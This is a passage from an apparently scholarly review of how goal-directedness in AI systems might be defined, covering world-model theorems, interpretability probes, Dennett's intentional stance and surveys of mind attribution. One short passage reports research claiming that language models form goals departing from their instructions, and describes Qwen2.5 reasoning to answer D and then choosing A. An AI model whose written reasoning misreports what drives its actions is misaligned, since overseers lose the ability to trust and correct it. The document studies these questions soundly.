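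The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the only belief an observer can assign to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast it with a detective who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose states change to reflect what he has found out. They don't yet have a measure of how far a system is from the doorstop. Without one, we learn little about a system's goals by showing that it "has a model", because anything that reliably keeps its surroundings in a certain condition counts as having one.

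### World models recovered from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can approximately reconstruct its world model without looking inside the agent. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that an action taken in one state will lead to another state.

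The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states never change and that at least two actions are available. The agent must follow a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

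The reconstruction uses goals that force the agent to choose. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed with probability 0.3, and an experimenter wants to recover this number. She tells the robot that it will make 100 attempts and must first press one of two buttons. If it presses the left button, it achieves its goal when the door opens at most k times. If it presses the right one, the door must open more than k times. The right button gives the better chance for k = 29, and the left one does for k = 30. By varying k and seeing where a perfect robot switches buttons, she learns that the door opens on about 30% of attempts.

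A less competent robot may switch at a slightly different point, so the error depends on δ as well as n. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with δ = 0.5. At n = 10,001, these limits are ten times smaller. So an agent that often fails at long tasks must still have an accurate model, provided it does reasonably well compared with what is possible. The exception is rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, even a perfect agent's error may be as large as 0.0045, more than four times P, so the agent need not have learned how likely the event is.

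Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result that agents need world models applies only when their goals take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate effect of its next action, even an optimal policy may contain no information about the probabilities.

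*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, δ has to be below 1/2. The door example shows why. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its button succeeds with a probability equal to the average of the two buttons' chances, which is always at least half of the better one. It would therefore satisfy the condition at δ = 1/2 without revealing anything about the door. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only has to be competent at a much smaller set of goals than all those of a given depth.

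These theorems derive something internal from behaviour, but they don't answer Block, because they use only the policy and so apply equally to a table of stored actions. The experimenter could recover the same world model from a table of everything a competent agent would do for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes the model, but don't show that the agent uses it for planning.

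The theorems also do not show that the agent has a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies all the goals. They are of limited help with Shah's question. An agent that satisfies the assumptions has learned enough about its environment that it could in principle pursue other goals there. The theorems do not show whether it will pursue one of them without being asked, or how it will behave in an environment with different probabilities.

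### Looking for goals inside networks

Xu and Rivera made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness inside language models by classifying their activations. They showed that sparse training feedback has a recognisable effect on the activations, but not that this effect is goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can work in general, because different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two sorting tasks, both easy enough for every network to learn. They then used another classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance.

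They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the experiment shows only that two kinds of classifier couldn't read the task from raw weights. Xu and Rivera instead used activations, which show what a network does with particular inputs. The weights determine everything these networks do, so they must have contained the information in some form. Someone could presumably have distinguished the two groups by giving the networks a few points to sort.

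Another of their objections is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow. An observer who could read its internal states perfectly would find "yellow", and would still need to know that the yellow things around the mouse were cheese to identify cheese as the goal. This limits how well goals can be read from internal states, though "yellow" would predict the mouse's behavior better than "cheese" if someone put a lemon in the maze.

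A brain may track progress towards a goal instead of representing the goal as a destination. Rajcic and Søgaard cite experiments by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mouse brains tracked how far the animal had got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If so, an observer looking for a representation of the reward could miss the part of the brain that guides the behaviour.

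Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have a better test than just detecting a signal. As Richens and colleagues describe it, they train a probe, a classifier that takes the network's activity as input, to find the part of that activity that represents, for example, the positions of the pieces in a board game. They then alter that part and check whether the network moves as if the pieces were somewhere else. If it does, the network is using the representation, whereas the probe's success alone shows only that the information is present. A similar test for a goal would alter the activity that seems to represent the destination and check whether the system heads somewhere else but still avoids obstacles equally well.

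Because the probe is trained too, this test may not show whether the model of the world is in the network, in the probe or partly in both. Richens and colleagues also warn that the test may be circular. Expecting the network to respond sensibly to the altered state comes close to assuming that it has a causal model of the world, which is what the researchers wanted to establish.

For language models, observers can also read the reasoning models write before they act. Researchers have used this reasoning to argue that models sometimes form goals that depart from their instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that interpreting it by hand is subjective, and that an artificial test may not show how often such goals would arise in real use or what harm they would do. A model's actions can also contradict its written reasoning, as when Qwen2.5 worked out that the answer was option D and then chose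 A. Written reasoning can help an observer decide between two goals that fit the same actions, but she needs to check it against what the model does when those goals require different actions.

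## Better explained for which observer

An observer who could calculate everything that happens inside a system would seem not to need goals to explain it. A heating engineer can already do this for a thermostat. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked, in effect, whether we would still have beliefs and desires if somebody understood us equally well. The same question arises for goal-directedness, because whether goals explain a system better may depend on the observer.

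### Nozick's Martians

Nozick imagined Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. In Dennett's version in *True Believers*, they see Wall Street as a mass of subatomic particles and can predict days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without treating anyone as a broker. The intentional stance would add nothing to their predictions about us, as it adds nothing to ours about a lectern. If something counts as a believer only when the stance improves predictions about it, people would be believers from our point of view but not from the Martians'.

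Dennett admitted that his earlier work had sometimes invited this reading, which he wanted to discourage. He describes two opposing views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective matter of what is inside the person. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends on the interests of the person asking. His own view draws on both, holding that belief is objective but can be discerned only by someone who adopts the intentional stance.

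Dennett replies to Nozick that the Martians would miss a real pattern, as someone might miss the bars in his noisy bar-code pictures. When the stockbroker orders shares, the pattern is what all the possible ways of placing the order have in common. Dennett compares this to understanding an engine, which requires realising that many different devices could go in the spark plug's socket without changing the engine's performance.

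Dennett also points out a flaw in his own story about a Martian who enters a predicting contest with a human. To compete, the Martian must already treat his opponent as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. Dennett considers disguising the human as a Martian, but he thinks the flaw is instructive. Beings who observe, theorise and communicate have to see themselves as having beliefs and desires, so the Martians have the concepts they would need to find the pattern in us.

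This reply works better for belief than for goal-directedness. To count people as believers, Dennett needs the stance to succeed, and he says that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective", whoever adopts it. The definition of goal-directedness also requires the goal explanation to be better than its rival. A Martian who had learned about goals would see the pattern but could still predict more from physics. He could even work out what the market would have done if the broker had placed the order differently. For him, the goal explanation would be correct but worse than the physical one.

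The pattern is a fact about the system, but whether the goal explanation is better also depends on the observer. That doesn't make it a matter of opinion. Whether a shelf is within reach depends on the person as well as the shelf, but anyone can check it with a tape measure.

### A scientist who has never heard of goals

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, ask when physical reasoning alone would lead someone to ideas resembling beliefs and goals. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who has no concept of a mind. Psychologists test children with a scene in which Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and Anne then moves it to another box. Asked where Sally will look for the marble, young children tend to point, wrongly, to the box it is in now. The ultra-scientist can't answer at all, because "look for" means nothing to her.

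A scientist is studying a small blob and knows nothing about its internal mechanism. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops from one of two chutes, 10 cm apart, within 5 seconds. The blob always starts from the same spot on the floor and never exceeds a certain speed. In over 90% of trials, it ends up directly under the chute the ball drops from within 5 seconds.

She can still predict where the blob will be after 3 seconds by reasoning back from where it will be after 5. Suppose its top speed is 2 cm per second and a line on the floor runs midway between the chutes, 5 cm from each. With 2 seconds left, the blob must be within 4 cm of its chute, so it must be on that chute's side of the line. McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation.

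The method tolerates some error. Suppose half of all releases favour the left chute, the ball falls as expected 99% of the time, and the blob ends up under the ball's chute 90% of the time. Also suppose that the blob can't reach one chute by travelling towards the other. Then at most 11% of all trials combine a release that favours the left chute with a blob that travels right. So the blob travels left in at least 1 − 0.11/0.5 = 78% of the trials where the release favours the left chute.

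The scientist could instead list the release settings that send the ball to each chute and use them to predict where the blob ends up. On a slope this rugged, the list would look like arbitrary numbers, so "the blob ends up where the ball falls" is far shorter. If every ball released to the left fell on the left, she would have no reason to mention the later event.

So far the blob might just be drawn to the ball by something like magnetism. To get something like a false belief, McGregor and Chrisley put the slope in a lead-lined box that closes after the ball is released. The scientist then switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts the ball to the other chute. Nothing in the closed box can affect the blob, so she should expect it to go where the ball would have fallen without the field, even though past trials suggest that it will go where the ball falls. She gets this prediction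 by asking what would bring the blob under the ball in an ordinary trial. The ordinary trial corresponds to a belief, and being under the ball to a goal.

McGregor and Chrisley use the same kind of reasoning against Dennett's Martian, who was amazed that anyone could predict Mr Gardner's arrival from one telephone call. They object that this Martian is only allowed to calculate forwards from the present state of every particle. He would be just as amazed if someone glanced at a rock on a slope with nothing to stop it and predicted that it would cross a line painted halfway down. So his amazement at the prediction about Mr Gardner doesn't show that he has missed a belief or a desire. If he is also allowed to reason back from where the rock will end up, the prediction about the rock no longer amazes him, and nobody has to ascribe a goal to the rock.

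They also find Dennett's account circular, since it explains the stance in terms of beliefs and belief in terms of the stance. Their own conditions describe the blob in purely physical terms but still depend on an observer, because one condition is that using both the earlier and the later state is the most practical way to predict the behaviour. A scientist who found a simple pattern in the release settings could predict the behaviour without referring to the blob's goal. The blob must somehow extract that information itself, because once the box has closed it has only the early part of the ball's path to go on.

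McGregor and Chrisley therefore treat the system and whoever is trying to understand it as a pair. They leave open how the limits of one relate to the abilities of the other. They claim only that their conditions are sufficient for this kind of explanation to be useful, and don't say whether the blob really has beliefs.

### Four choices behind the word "agent"

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on several prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They use an existing definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Judging whether a system has any one of these features requires a choice.

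An observer has to draw a boundary around the system before she can identify its inputs and outputs. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program that contains a neural network, the agent could be the whole network together with its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The best policy can depend on which boundary the observer chooses.

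To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, an observer has to choose which causes to consider. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the variables in a causal model determine which parts of it look like agents.

She also needs a principle for excluding meaningless goals. Without one, she could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. She also has to decide what counts as adapting. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it responds differently to different inputs, but it never changes its response to the same input.

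Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work. They argue convincingly that somebody has to make these choices, but less convincingly that the choices are arbitrary, since a frame can be better or worse for a given purpose.

Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physics has exact rules for converting a speed measured on a train into one measured from the platform. Nobody has such rules for agency, so two researchers with different frames have no general way to convert results from one frame to the other. Because they can still agree on what follows within each frame, this position is less sceptical than Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory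 power, but the Martian example shows that this power also depends on the observer.

### Indispensability as evidence

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) keeps Dennett's method but changes what it establishes. He argues that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls its actions through its own intentional states. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it that way.

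List thinks Dennett's own criterion makes agency depend too much on the observer. List treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, especially if we can't do without that explanation, but not as what agency consists in. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having one. He also compares agency to gravity. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains what they observe, but they don't conclude that gravity consists in being a good explanation.

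He also argues that a mechanical description at one level doesn't rule out an agent at a higher one. If someone raises an arm to vote "yes", the intention to vote explains the movement better than their exact brain state does. The arm would have stayed down without the intention, but it would still have gone up if the intention had been the same and the brain state slightly different. Similarly, an AI system's representations and goals may sometimes explain its actions better than its low-level algorithm does.

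This answers part of Nozick's objection. If agency is a real property, it exists even if the Martians can predict us without it, just as gravity would exist even if we didn't know about it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because even the Martians need gravity in their physics, whereas only those who can't do the Martians' calculations need the intentional stance. List could answer that physics alone doesn't identify the intention as what made the difference to the vote. But his account still can't supply the missing definition of goal-directedness, because he defines an intentional agent as something "capable of acting in a goal-directed manner".

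### How people apply the stance

In practice, the observer is usually a person who simply finds it natural to talk about a system's goals. Even ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, produced this reaction. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and must have known it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that he hadn't realised such brief contact with a simple program could induce delusions in normal people.

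Technical knowledge doesn't always protect people from attributing too much of a mind to a system. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and sought legal representation for it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that few if any experts agreed.

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, studied the reaction more systematically. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenarios, each a series of three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. For each one, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. Their answers leaned somewhat towards the mechanical explanation, but a substantial number favoured the mental one.

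These answers show which descriptions people find plausible after seeing what the robot did. Nobody had to predict its next action, so the study doesn't test whether goals explain its behaviour better. The descriptions were also hard to word. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the draft sentences, without seeing the pictures, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The sentences meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3, and Marchesi and colleagues had to revise 15 of their 35 pairs.

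*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a survey in which 410 American adults rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for ten capacities related to intelligence, including planning, choosing and deciding, and 12 for ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. In a separate question, 57% allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. The survey dates from mid-2024, so it may not reflect how people see more recent models.

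The same people also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing advice. They believed the advice came from ChatGPT, but Colombatto and colleagues had taken it from earlier participants. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed the advice much more often. It was right only 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers, and taking it didn't significantly improve their results. People's view of ChatGPT's mind affected how much they relied on the advice, even though that view was unrelated to the advice's quality.

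Averaging many people's judgements wouldn't necessarily produce a sound standard. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, start from the observation that people differ in how readily they take the stance towards robots. *AI models as consciousness attributors* reports a survey in which the same feature of a language model's dialogue made some people more inclined to think the model was conscious and others less inclined.

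Knowing more about AI also doesn't reliably make people less inclined to ascribe minds to it, though the example of the engineer and the thermostat might suggest that it does. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, Americans more familiar with AI systems were more likely to attribute consciousness to language models. Being conscious is different from having goals, but *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that people consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge don't have them. They do this most when the systems use language and respond to what people say.

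### Three possible observers

A definition could avoid this variation by specifying its observer. The table compares an ordinary person, a reasoner with unlimited computation and full physical knowledge (like the Martians), and a machine with explicitly stated limits.

| Observer | Thermostat | Person | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Goal, unless he knows the switching rule | Goal | Varies from one observer to another |
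| Unlimited reasoner | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Machine with stated limits | Mechanism | Goal, within any realistic limits | Depends on the limits and on what it has to predict |

If the observer is an ordinary person, the definition stays close to everyday usage, and it counts other people as goal-directed, which is hard to dispute. But whether the thermostat counts as goal-directed then depends on whether the observer has read its manual, and a network could count as more goal-directed if its developers gave it a friendlier way of talking.

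The unlimited reasoner has no such weaknesses, but it makes the definition useless because goals never improve on the predictions it can make from physics. Taking away its knowledge of the physical details helps only a little. If it has to work from behaviour alone and prefers short descriptions, mentioning a person's goals may well shorten the description, but the invariance theorem limits the reduction to roughly the length of a general planner. If it also has the network's weights, it can predict the network's behaviour by running it. The definition must therefore specify what an unlimited observer knows.

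A machine with stated limits seems the best choice of observer. We would have to specify its programming language, the information it receives and the number of operations it may use for each prediction. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token. A machine that has the weights and is allowed 10¹³ operations can calculate the probabilities of the next token exactly, so assuming a goal wouldn't improve its predictions. With only 10⁹ operations, the machine can't run the network, but it may predict much better by assuming that the network wants to finish the user's task.

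The result also depends on what the machine has to predict. Following the network through a task of 100,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, far more than either machine can perform. A goal that does not help predict the next token may therefore still be the best available way to predict how the task will end, provided the network tends to achieve that goal.

Any single limit on computation is a choice, so researchers could report how much a goal improves prediction over a range of limits. The thermostat's rule needs only a comparison or two per reading, so the goal wouldn't improve prediction even for a very weak machine. In predicting a person, the goal would help any machine that people could build, because none could follow every particle in a human body. For the network, the goal's advantage would shrink as the permitted computation grew. Faster hardware wouldn't change these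 results, though it might change which limits researchers consider realistic.
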